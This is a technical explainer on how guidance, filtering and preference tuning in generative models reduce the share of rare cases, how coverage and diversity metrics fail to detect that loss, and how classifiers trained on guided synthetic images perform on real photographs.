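# Does strong steering of generative models remove the rare cases that safety needs?

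## Steering, coverage and why rare cases matter

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data after training on a large collection of examples. Its outputs vary by chance, so an image model asked twice for a street scene produces two different streets. Each run draws one sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to everything the model could produce. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) contrasts sampling with optimization. If half the probability lies near each of two separate peaks, an optimizer succeeds by returning one peak, while a sampler has to reach both in the right proportions.

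Developers usually want pictures that match the prompt or answers that people find helpful, rather than samples from the raw distribution. Steering is any method that makes a model's outputs show a wanted attribute more often. Guidance pushes a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, harder toward its prompt during sampling. Filtering discards unwanted training data or outputs. Preference tuning trains the model toward outputs that people prefer, or that score highly under a reward model that imitates people's ratings.

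Probabilities sum to one, so steering a model toward some outputs makes others less likely. The safety worry is about rare cases, defined here as kinds of situation that make up 1% or less of the distribution of interest, such as a pedestrian lying on an unlit road or a poison request disguised as chemistry homework. A system may have few chances to learn about these cases, and mistakes in them can do serious harm.

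### One formula for three methods

In the ideal case, guidance, filtering and preference tuning all change the distribution in the same way:

new probability ∝ old probability × weight

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Reweighting multiplies the probability of every output by its weight, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The methods differ only in where the weight comes from.

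With a filter, the weight is the chance that an output gets through. A yes/no filter has weights of 1 and 0. A softer filter might give each output an attribute score between 0 and 1 and pass it with that probability, so the weight is the score. Three such filters in a row, each with its own random draw, give a weight equal to the score cubed. Selection by people works similarly. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues showed that curation implicitly optimizes a fixed preference signal. For example, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model repeatedly retrained on curated images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred class.

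Guidance has a strength, s, where s = 0 means ordinary sampling from the prompt. (Many papers and tools use w = 1 + s instead.) *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal guided distribution multiplies each image's ordinary probability by a score raised to the power s. The score is the probability of the prompt given the image, according to a classifier implicit in the model.

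Preference tuning commonly maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with coefficient α, for moving away from the original model. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives the exact solution, which again reweights the original distribution, this time by exp(reward/α). If the reward is the logarithm of the attribute score, this weight is the score to the power 1/α, so a weak penalty acts like strong guidance. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) shows that the solution approaches the original distribution as α grows very large, and keeps only the outputs with the highest reward as α approaches zero.

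Real procedures only approximate this target. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyzes the approximation used in most practical reward guidance. Within a single cluster of outputs, it removes too much variation. In one bell-shaped example, with reward strength times variance equal to 1, exact reweighting keeps a third of the variance and the crudest version of the approximation keeps about 14%. Between clusters, the approximation can move too little probability. Given two equal clusters and a flat penalty on one of them, exact reweighting moves nearly all the probability to the other as the penalty grows, but the approximate sampler leaves half in each, because it follows the slope of the reward and a flat penalty has none. So a rare case in its own cluster may survive guidance better than exact reweighting predicts, while unusual members of a common cluster may vanish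 faster.

### A rare case with a one percent share

Suppose 99% of a model's outputs are common cases that score 0.9 on the wanted attribute, and 1% are rare cases that score 0.3. Each output's weight is its score raised to the power s.

At s = 1, the common cases have a weight of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the rare case has a weight of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Dividing by the total, 0.894, gives the rare case a share of 0.34%. The ratio of common to rare starts at 99 to 1, and each unit of s multiplies it by 0.9/0.3 = 3. In 10,000 samples, the expected number of rare cases falls from 100 at s = 0 to 34 at s = 1, 3.7 at s = 3 and 0.4 at s = 5.

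This decline comes from the rare case's lower score, not its rarity. If rare and common cases both score 0.9, the rare case keeps its 1% share at any steering strength. If the rare case scores 0.9 and the common cases 0.3, steering makes the rare case more frequent, raising it to 294 in 10,000 at s = 1 and 2,143 at s = 3. Common cases can also decline if they score low. If night scenes make up 40% of all street pictures and score 0.3 against 0.9 for daylight, steering at s = 3 cuts their share to 2.4%.

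Steering removes samples that score badly on the attribute, and these are often the rare ones, because a classifier tends to be surest about typical examples. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, describe how classifier guidance produces too many typical members of a class and too few unusual ones. They reversed the guidance to push samples toward images the classifier was less sure of, and added a second push to keep the images realistic. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the reversed sampler covered more of the variety in the real images at comparable overall quality. This resembles using a negative s in the formula. At s = −1, the share of the rare case above nearly triples, to 2.9%.

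### Still possible, or frequent enough to learn from

If a case has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

since (1 − p)^n is the chance of missing it every time. For the example above:

| Guidance strength s | Share of the rare case | Chance of at least one in 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of one | Samples to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
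| 0 | 1% | over 99.99% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.34% | over 99.99% | about 890 | about 30,000 |
| 3 | 0.037% | 98% | about 8,000 | about 267,000 |
| 5 | 0.0042% | 34% | about 72,000 | about 2.4 million |

If the rare case has any weight above zero, someone with enough computing power can in principle sample until it appears. Only a weight of zero removes it completely. A filter that rejects everything scoring below 0.5 would do that here. Keeping the better-scoring of two candidates nearly removes it, because the rare case then gets through only when both candidates are rare, which happens once in 10,000 draws.

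A case that a model can still produce may be too rare to train on. In the row for s = 3, a set of 10,000 samples almost certainly contains the case, but if a developer sets aside 2,000 of them for testing, the test set has only a 53% chance of including even one example. Examples are scarcer still when the case varies. If it comes in ten equally likely forms, the 34 examples left at s = 1 average only three or four per form. The number of examples needed depends on the learner, the task and how much the case varies, so there is no universal threshold.

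Coverage, in the broad sense, is the share of a reference set of cases, including rare ones, that a model generates or a dataset contains often enough to matter.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers seldom know the share of each named case in a model's outputs, so they rely on summary scores. For images, the usual first step is to use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have numbers that are close together.

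*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines the scores that recur most often. Recall uses a sphere around each generated sample that reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbor. It is the fraction of real samples that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage uses spheres around the real samples instead, each reaching the k-th nearest real neighbor, and is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one generated sample. Density uses the same spheres as coverage to measure realism. It is the average number of spheres that contain a generated sample, divided by k. Its expected value is 1 when the real and generated distributions are identical, but it can exceed 1 when outputs cluster where real samples are most concentrated, so a high density doesn't show whether a rare case is present.

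Recall can miss much of the diversity lost to steering. When Naeem and colleagues lowered the share of nine clusters together in a ten-cluster distribution, recall showed no loss of diversity until 90% of the samples were in the tenth. Reweighting thins out everything that scores badly in much the same way, without emptying any cluster, so recall can stay high through most of the decline. Outliers also distort recall because they stretch the spheres. Adding odd-looking images to the generated samples raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. Coverage fell gradually in the ten-cluster test and changed by less than 2% with the outliers.

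The coverage score is still a poor measure of whether a model produces a particular rare case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 real images show the case, and k = 5, the value Naeem and colleagues recommend. Their formula gives the score's expected value when real and generated samples follow the same distribution. If the rare images form a separate cluster and the generated ones are typical of it, the expected score on those 100 images is 97% when the model produces 100 images of the case, 78% when it produces 34 and 18% when it produces 4. The drop from 100 generated images to 4 lowers the score on the full set of 10,000 by less than one percentage point. A developer who has labels for the rare case can compute the score on that subset, but one without labels could easily mistake the loss for noise.

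Rare cases that differ from common ones in a single detail are harder still. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested twelve such metrics with simple checks. One check hides a large difference in one dimension among many identical dimensions, and all twelve metrics, including recall, density and coverage, failed it. Räisä and colleagues attribute most of these failures to distance, because the identical dimensions outweigh the one that differs. Their checks use artificial data, and some results are fragile. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which proposes replacement scores, reran the benchmark with its original code and got seven results that differed from the published ones.

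*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines a measure of diversity that needs no real data for comparison. It uses n outputs and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items. The pairwise similarities form an n × n matrix, which is divided by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix are never negative and sum to one, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). This is the effective number of distinct items, which is 1 if all the outputs are the same and n if every pair has similarity 0.

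*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) proves that when items are identical within groups and have no similarity between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares. Two such groups with shares of 99% and 1% score 1.06, and losing the rare group lowers the score to 1.00. Pasarkar and Dieng therefore add a setting, q, which is 1 in the original score. Lowering q gives rare groups more influence, and at q = 0.1 the same two groups score 1.72.

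Pasarkar and Dieng's own tests of the original Vendi score gave mixed results. The score was about 3 for a toy collection of colored shapes, although there were four kinds, one of them very rare. In simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, removing a state that makes up roughly 1% of the samples changed the score significantly at q = 1 and q = 0.5, but hardly at all at extreme values of q. But Pasarkar and Dieng knew which state they had removed, and a lower score alone does not identify what is missing or even what kind of loss occurred. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on collections that differed only in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. No measure responded to only one of these differences. The paper ranked the Vendi score at q =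 1 second for general use, after graph entropy, but each step in its test of category numbers added ten categories, a far bigger change than the loss of a single 1% case.

Distances between whole distributions can also be small when a rare case disappears. Suppose a filter deletes the 1% case. Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is then 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which is the usual penalty in preference tuning, is also about 0.01, so a tuned model is barely penalized for dropping the case. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the old model produces outputs that the new one never will.

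### Varied answers and covered situations

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another, whether to one prompt or to many. Low diversity can be right. For example, an assistant should always tell someone who reports a smell of gas to leave the building and call the emergency line, so its answers to that prompt should have almost no diversity.

Coverage of situations is separate from variety in responses. It is the range of situations included in an assistant's training or testing, such as a smell of gas or a person who cannot get out of a building. An assistant can phrase its advice on the same five household problems in a thousand ways and still be unprepared for a sixth. It can also train on every kind of emergency and learn a single correct response to each.

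Steering that narrows coverage can affect safety when one model's outputs become another system's training data or tests. An image generator that produces only clear weather is a minor annoyance to someone who wants a picture, but a pedestrian detector trained on those pictures gets no examples of fog. Gaps in generated tests are harder to notice, because a system can pass without being tested on the missing situations. When developers train each new model on the outputs of the last, the losses can compound into what researchers call model collapse.

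In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues trained image classifiers only on pictures from thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested the classifiers on real photographs. With class names as prompts, accuracy fell as the generators got newer, even though the newer ones follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues link the fall to a narrower, more aesthetic range of images, though the newer models also rendered textures less faithfully. The experiments used a low guidance setting, so strong guidance during sampling is an unlikely cause. Detailed prompts improved the classifiers but made the generated sets more compact, with high density and low coverage, so a lower coverage score did not always go with worse training data.

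## How guidance narrows what a diffusion model produces

Guidance is applied during sampling and does not change the trained network. A user can get either varied pictures or near-duplicates from the same model by changing only the guidance strength s.

### From noise to a guided picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real pictures, from a faint speckle to pure static, and teaching a neural network to predict the noise. Sampling reverses this process, starting from static. The network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts part of it, and these steps repeat at slightly lower noise levels until a clean picture remains. Early steps determine the layout and the main subject, and later steps add detail.

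A text-to-image network takes the prompt as an extra input. An older method, classifier guidance, used a second network to score how well the noisy picture matched the wanted class, and moved the picture in whatever direction raised the score. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, made the second network unnecessary. They hid the prompt in a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler extrapolates:

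guided prediction = ε(x, c) + s × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ε(x, c) is the prediction with the prompt and ε(x) is the prediction without it. At s = 0 the sampler uses only ε(x, c). At s = 5 it adds five times the difference ε(x, c) − ε(x). Real settings are often this high. According to Metzer and colleagues, one recommended value for the image generator FLUX.2 Klein 4B is s = 5.25.

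### The distribution that guidance aims at

Reverse the sign of the predicted noise, divide it by the noise level, and the result is the slope of the log-probability: the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable fastest. Combining two predictions therefore combines two slopes, and the guided slope is that of

(1 + s) log p(x|c) − s log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, p(x|c)/p(x) equals p(c|x)/p(c), and p(c) is the same for every picture. Taking the exponential gives

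guided distribution ∝ p(x|c) × p(c|x)^s

This is the reweighting described earlier. The classifier that supplies p(c|x) exists only in the difference between the two predictions. Nobody trains it, but it can classify images. When Metzer and colleagues used it to sort 300 ImageNet photographs into ten classes, it was right up to 91% of the time, and most of its errors were between similar breeds of cat or dog.

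The weight is largest for pictures that are distinctive of the prompt, which need not be the most typical ones. Suppose a single number describes each picture. Pictures that match the prompt follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and all pictures follow one with mean 0 and variance 2. The most common matching picture is at 1, but the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) peaks at 2. As s grows, the ideal guided distribution becomes narrower and its center moves from 1 toward 2.

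### Why real samplers miss the target

The derivation above holds at one noise level at a time, but a sampler has to pass through all of them. Many clean pictures could produce the same noisy picture. To reach the ideal distribution, the sampler would have to use the average of p(c|x)^(1+s) over those clean pictures. Guidance instead averages p(c|x) first and then raises the result to the power 1 + s. The two results are equal at s = 0 and differ more as s grows.

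In the one-number example, the equations for a deterministic sampler (one that adds no fresh noise along the way) have an exact solution:

| Guidance strength s | Ideal mean | Ideal variance | Sampler's mean | Sampler's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.06 |

The sampler produces a narrower distribution than the formula specifies. At s = 4, the center of that distribution is also past the point where the classifier is most confident.

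Guidance reduces the share of rare pictures much more on the low side than on the distinctive side. At s = 0, 1% of the matching pictures lie below −1.33 and another 1% lie above 3.33, on the distinctive side. At s = 2, the share below −1.33 falls to about 3 in 100,000 under the ideal distribution and about 1 in 70 billion from the sampler. The share above 3.33 falls only to about 0.5% under the ideal distribution and 0.4% from the sampler.

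Metzer and colleagues credit two earlier papers with showing that guided samplers do not produce the reweighted distribution. *What Does Guidance Do?* (Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) found that strong guidance pushes samples toward the edge of the region that a class occupies. *Classifier-Free Guidance Is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2025) describes guided sampling as alternating between denoising and sharpening. Later methods get closer to the reweighted distribution by repeatedly adding and removing noise, or by running many samples in parallel and resampling them by weight.

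The error can also preserve variety. In a one-dimensional example with several peaks, Metzer and colleagues show that a guided sampler keeps some probability in a peak that is absent from the ideal distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi found the same for reward guidance.

*Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic et al., ICLR 2026) studies the distortion in Gaussian mixtures, where each class is a bell-shaped cluster, and finds that the sharpening vanishes in high dimension. Intuitively, more dimensions give more clues to the class, so the class is settled while the picture is still very noisy. After that, the two predictions agree and guidance has no difference left to exaggerate. Measurements on real image models still find a large loss of variety, even though these models work in thousands of dimensions. Unlike a class in the mixture, a prompt such as "a dog in space"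 does not pick out a neat cluster far from all others.

### What stronger alignment costs

The most detailed of these measurements come from Metzer and colleagues (November 2026), who first prove how good any guided sampler could be. For any distribution q of generated pictures, they define two quantities relative to ordinary sampling at s = 0:

- The alignment gain, A, is the rise in the average of log p(c|x), the implicit classifier's log-probability for the prompt.
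- The distributional cost, C, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the ordinary distribution for the prompt.

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Halving a probability changes its logarithm by about 0.69 nats.

The divergence of q from the ideal guided distribution equals C − s × A plus a constant that depends only on s. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So for a given C, only the ideal guided distribution reaches the largest possible alignment gain. This limit applies to every way of sampling from the model and to fine-tuned versions of it.

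Along this best possible curve, the slope dC/dA equals s. Near s = 0, a small gain in alignment barely raises C, while at s = 5 it raises C by five times the gain. The curve is therefore convex. In the one-number example, going from s = 0 to s = 2 increases alignment by 0.31 nats and C by 0.22. Going from s = 2 to s = 4 increases C by another 0.22 but alignment by only 0.08.

Metzer and colleagues then measure coverage, in a sense of their own, by comparing the guided pictures with everything that the model produces without a prompt. They define the loss as the divergence of q from this unconditional distribution, p(x), and it splits into two parts:

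divergence from p(x) = C + average over q of log[p(x|c)/p(x)]

The second part exceeds its value at s = 0 by exactly A. Guidance therefore reduces coverage by A + C, the alignment gain plus the distributional cost. Even a perfect sampler loses coverage as it gains alignment, and an imperfect one loses more because its C is larger for the same A.

Some of this loss is harmless. The A part includes loss the user asked for, since a model that follows the prompt "a red bus" more closely produces fewer pictures that don't match it. The C part counts every departure from the model's unguided output, including the removal of malformed pictures. Yuan, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance*, point out that unguided text-to-image models often produce unacceptable pictures because small errors build up over the sampling steps.

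Metzer and colleagues measure A and C for a real sampler by adding up the squared difference between the two predictions along each sampling run. This takes almost no extra computation, because guidance already computes both predictions. For the ideal distribution, they use a slower procedure that samples it separately at each noise level. They stop most measurements while the pictures are still fairly noisy, because errors in the network dominate after that. The results therefore mainly describe coarse features such as the subject and layout.

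Much of the loss from guidance is avoidable in principle, because the guided samplers lost far more than the minimum needed for their alignment gain. For the zebra class of DiT-XL/2, an image model trained on ImageNet, the sampler at s = 2 lost at least 10.1 nats, while an ideal distribution with the same alignment gain would lose 3.9. At s = 4, the figures were at least 43 and 11.

Guidance also affected classes differently. For goldfish, it raised alignment quickly with little change to the distribution. For coral reefs, alignment rose slowly even when the distribution changed a lot, and the images contained more coral.

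Adaptive Projected Guidance, which modifies the guidance term to prevent garish colors, recovered part of the difference for some models. In three tests on FLUX.2, it gained about 20% to 30% more alignment than standard guidance at equal cost. On six ImageNet classes with DiT-XL/2, the change ranged from a 15% loss to a 19% gain.

### Prompts lose variety at different speeds

Metzer and colleagues checked their coverage index on 100 ImageNet classes against the Vendi score, which is the effective number of distinct items in a set. They used rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the classes in the same order and are near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

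| What the index predicts | Rank correlation with the Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Variety of real photographs in each class | 0.60 |
| Variety of unguided samples in each class | 0.63 |
| Variety lost under the ideal distribution, s = 0.5 and s = 1 | 0.79 and 0.75 |
| Variety lost with the real sampler, s = 0.5 and s = 1 | 0.53 and 0.46 |

The last row matters most to users because it describes the pictures they get. With a correlation of about 0.5, the index only moderately predicts which classes lose the most variety. These tests also used much weaker guidance than people normally choose. The index is better at comparing settings within one class. In 28 of 30 classes, it ranked guidance strengths between 0 and 4 in the same order as the Vendi score. The Vendi score leveled off before reaching 1 because pose, viewpoint and background kept varying after guidance had fixed the main content.

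A second check used no similarity scores. If a prompt selects the matching pictures from everything the model can make, the index should equal their share. Metzer and colleagues counted how many of 118,287 everyday photographs in the COCO collection matched each of 41 prompts, such as "a dog" and "a pizza". They then compared these shares with the index for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without guidance. Apart from a constant offset, the two agreed fairly well. Halving a prompt's share of the photographs raised the measured loss by about 0.63 nats, close to the expected 0.69.

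Guidance narrows the pictures FLUX.2 produces more for some prompts than for others. At s = 0, samples for each prompt vary widely in layout, light, pose and style. At s = 5.25, pictures of corgis in space are near-copies in which each dog rides a bicycle in the same position against a galaxy, and only the bike and the lighting differ. Pictures of houses still show different buildings and framing at s = 12. Metzer and colleagues ranked twenty prompts by coverage loss at s = 5.25 on both FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Scenery lost the least, and most of the heaviest losses were in composite scenes, such as a hedgehog with a crown on a throne made of pizza.

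This pattern is a problem for anyone who generates rare cases by describing them. An unusual scene often combines familiar things, and strong guidance may produce many near-copies of one version of it. Twenty prompts are too few to establish a rule, but the problem is easy to check for by looking at a batch of outputs.

Using a larger model did not prevent this narrowing either. At the same guidance strength, the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 placed zebras in natural surroundings, while the 9-billion-parameter version placed them on a plain white background.

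A developer cannot tell from the coverage index whether a particular rare case has gone, because the index is a single number for the whole distribution and its only reference is the unconditional distribution. Deleting a 1% case would contribute about 0.01 nats, too little to notice beside the 10 or more nats measured for zebras at s = 2, so the developer still has to count how often the case appears.

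### Ways to keep more of the variety

For a given gain in alignment, even a better sampler must lose at least as much coverage as the ideal distribution does. It can still reduce any loss beyond that minimum, or give up some alignment where alignment matters little.

One option is to guide only at middle noise levels, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, choose the interval separately for each class. They add noise to real pictures of every class and track when the classes become statistically indistinguishable. They then skip guidance at both the highest and the low noise levels. At the highest levels every picture looks like static, so guidance has no class differences to use. At low levels the class is already distinct from all others, and more guidance would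 mostly reduce the variety within it.

Ramachandran and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion on species that are scarce in its training data. Compared with guidance at every noise level, recall rose from 0.15 to 0.18 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and from 0.14 to 0.17 on a set of 200 bird species. Precision, which measures realism, also rose. The gains are small and concern rare classes that the user names in the prompt, so they do not show whether the model still produced unusual members of a class.

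Condition annealing makes the prompt temporarily vaguer instead of weakening the guidance. In *CADS* (2024), Sadat and colleagues add noise to the prompt's numerical representation early in sampling and gradually remove it. The image's layout can then form under a vague version of the prompt, and its details under the exact version.

Another approach changes what the sampler extrapolates away from. Karras and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replace the prediction without a prompt by the prediction of a weaker model that has the prompt. The weight in the formula becomes

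[p(x|c) under the strong model / p(x|c) under the weak model]^s

Both models receive the prompt, so a picture no longer gains extra weight for being distinctive of the prompt. Instead, any picture, including a rare case, gains weight if the better model assigns it a higher probability than the worse model does, and loses weight if the better model assigns it a lower one.

Yuan and colleagues compared standard guidance with guidance by a weaker model on artificial data with clusters inside clusters. With four complex classes and a well-trained model, standard guidance pushed samples into the dense parts of each class and missed the sparse parts, which the weaker model's guidance kept. But with 24 simple classes and a poorly trained model, the weaker model's guidance left samples outside every class or in the wrong one, and standard guidance corrected these errors.

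Yuan and colleagues therefore use standard guidance at high noise levels and weak-model guidance at low ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with prompts from COCO, this raised a predicted human preference score from 29.2 to 29.7 and an aesthetic score from 5.28 to 5.72. Neither score measures variety, so the evidence that this kind of guidance keeps the sparse parts of a class comes from the artificial data.

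*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting noise for a whole batch of pictures and leaves guidance unchanged. One pass through the network gives a rough preview of the picture each starting noise will produce. The method puts the similarities between previews into a matrix and adjusts the noise to increase the matrix's determinant. For two previews with similarity r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For a larger batch, the determinant also approaches zero when one preview is nearly a combination of the others, even if no two are alike. A penalty keeps each preview close to its original version, because without it the pictures become cartoonish or discolored.

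Lee and colleagues first tested the new method on artificial data with 16 clusters in two rings. The eight outer clusters shared 20% of the probability, or 2.5% each if split equally. Standard guidance missed the outer ring entirely, while the new method reached all 16 clusters. On Stable Diffusion 3, the new method raised the average Vendi score of five pictures per prompt from 4.25 to 4.40, out of a maximum of 5.

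The coverage score, which compares the generated pictures with real photographs, rose on Stable Diffusion 3 but fell on two older models. In batches of five on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the determinant gave almost the same Vendi score as penalizing the sum of the pairwise similarities (4.802 against 4.801, up from 4.735 with ordinary sampling). A method that pushes pictures apart also does not account for how often each kind should occur, so it can bring a missing case back without restoring its proper share.

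Sampling can also aim directly at the sparse regions, as the reversed classifier guidance of Singh and colleagues does. Its second push keeps the pictures realistic by raising the classifier's confidence in the network's current estimate of the finished picture.

On ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, the model had a recall of 0.53 with ordinary classifier guidance and 0.63 without guidance. Two settings of the reversed sampler raised recall to 0.65 and 0.67, but they also worsened FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), from 2.1 without guidance to 3.0 and 4.2. Most of the gain in recall over ordinary guidance therefore came from turning guidance off, and reversing it added a little more.

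Strong steering does not always reduce measured variety. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) use example pictures of the target to steer a model trained without labels. At high noise levels, they nudge the sample according to how the target's average and main patterns of variation differ from the full dataset's. At lower noise levels, they use activation steering, which adds a learned direction to the network's internal signals.

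On CIFAR-10, 96.6% of the resulting pictures belonged to the intended class and recall, a measure of variety, was 0.442, both the highest of the three methods compared. Classifier guidance reached 86.0% and 0.430, and a method that uses an off-the-shelf classifier reached 77.1% and 0.362. So one steering method can give better control than another without reducing variety. But the comparison has no unsteered baseline, so it does not show whether steering itself reduces variety. Recall can also stay high while rare cases become less common.

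How the direction is learned also seems to matter. For the kuvasz, a white dog breed, Wang and colleagues compared their learned direction with a simple difference between average activations. The simple difference produced many similar dogs standing in profile, and a classifier recognized 6.2% of them as the right breed. The learned direction produced more varied poses, and the classifier recognized 30.5%.

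Steering can also make a rare case common. Blond men make up 1% of the training pictures in the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, and 97% of the blond people in it are women, so steering toward "blond" alone also tends to steer toward "female". Wang and colleagues combined separate directions for gender and hair color, and 68.4% of the resulting faces had both attributes, compared with 46.7% for an earlier method that used an off-the-shelf classifier. But across the four combinations of gender and hair color, their faces were further from real photographs than the earlier method's, and the test did not measure how much the blond men differed from one another.

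## What happens to classifiers trained on generated images

Adamkiewicz and colleagues judged image generators by training classifiers on the generated pictures and testing them on real photographs. In such tests, the prompts supply the labels, so every picture generated from "goldfish" is labeled a goldfish. A classifier can do badly because the pictures lack variety, or because they have wrong labels or unrealistic details.

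### How much guidance is too much

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured how guidance strength affects such classifiers, using generators that are now several years old. They built 54 artificial versions of ImageNet, each with 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, about the size of the real training set. Some versions used only the class name as a prompt. Others added a machine-written caption of a real ImageNet photograph, as in "Tench, a man holding a fish". With Stable Diffusion as the generator, accuracy on real photographs was:

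| Guidance strength s | Prompt: class name | Prompt: class name and caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.1% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 54.1% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 33.6% | 47.0% |
| 6.5 | 31.2% | 40.4% |
| 9 | 26.1% | 33.6% |

The best guidance setting is between s = 0.5 and s = 1. With Imagen, a Google image generator, classifier accuracy rose from 58.5% without guidance to 61.5% at s = 0.5, and was 60.6% at s = 1. People who want attractive pictures from Stable Diffusion usually choose about s = 6.5, which lowers accuracy here by 15 to 17 points.

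Fan and colleagues explain the peak with two measures. Recognizability is how reliably a classifier trained on real photographs identifies the intended class, and diversity is how widely the pictures of one class spread in that classifier's internal features. With class names as prompts, raising s from 0.5 to 9 increased recognizability from 0.50 to 0.79 and lowered diversity from 0.78 to 0.52. The most recognizable pictures in the Stable Diffusion tests produced the worst classifier. High diversity alone did not produce an accurate classifier either. At s = 1, the most diverse of nine prompt styles had a recognizability of only 0.32, and its classifier was the least accurate of the nine, at 38.4%.

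Generating more pictures does little to repair the damage. Up to about 4 million pictures, the classifier's error on real photographs (measured as a loss, where lower is better) followed a power law:

loss ∝ (1/D)^k

Doubling the number of training images, D, divides the loss by 2^k. With class names as prompts and the usual strong guidance, k was so small that adding images barely reduced the loss. Weaker guidance and more varied prompts raised k, but never to the value for real photographs.

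The sweep does not isolate the effect of losing rare cases. If each class lost a case that makes up 1% of its photographs under strong guidance, and the classifier then failed on all of those photographs, overall accuracy would fall by at most one point. A 15-point fall must therefore also reflect worse performance on common cases, such as ordinary poses and backgrounds.

Some gaps come from the generator's training rather than from steering. Fan and colleagues found classes, such as tiger cats and vine snakes, that Stable Diffusion could not generate correctly, and adding more generated pictures of these classes barely helped. They consider this the main reason generated pictures are worse than real ones for training classifiers. For other classes, such as oxen and station wagons, generated pictures eventually gave better results than real ones.

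### Newer generators at the same guidance strength

Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept guidance at s = 1 and varied the generator. With each of thirteen models, they generated 100,000 pictures, 500 in each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each set and tested it on 10,000 real photographs, where random guessing would get 0.5% right. They also used the pictures from five of the models to train object detectors, which find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The detection score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes.

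| Training pictures (prompt: class name) | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator | Detection AP on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% | 11.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% | 6.1 |
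| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% | 3.1 |

The decline is large but uneven. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, each reached 30.5%, less than Stable Diffusion 3.0 reached a year later. Part of the trend comes from distilled models, which produce a picture in very few steps. SDXL's distilled version reached 10.3%.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but 9.9% of real photographs. It had learned its training data well, so failed training cannot explain its low accuracy on photographs. Across all thirteen generators, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.8, so a developer who tested only on pictures from the same generator would tend to choose one of the worst sources of training data for classifying photographs.

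### Too little variety, or bad texture?

Guidance may still contribute indirectly, even though its setting was the same for every model. The developers of FLUX.1-dev, for example, trained it to imitate the guided outputs of another model, so its pictures can lack variety even when the user chooses weak guidance. Developers also tune many newer generators to produce pictures that people find attractive.

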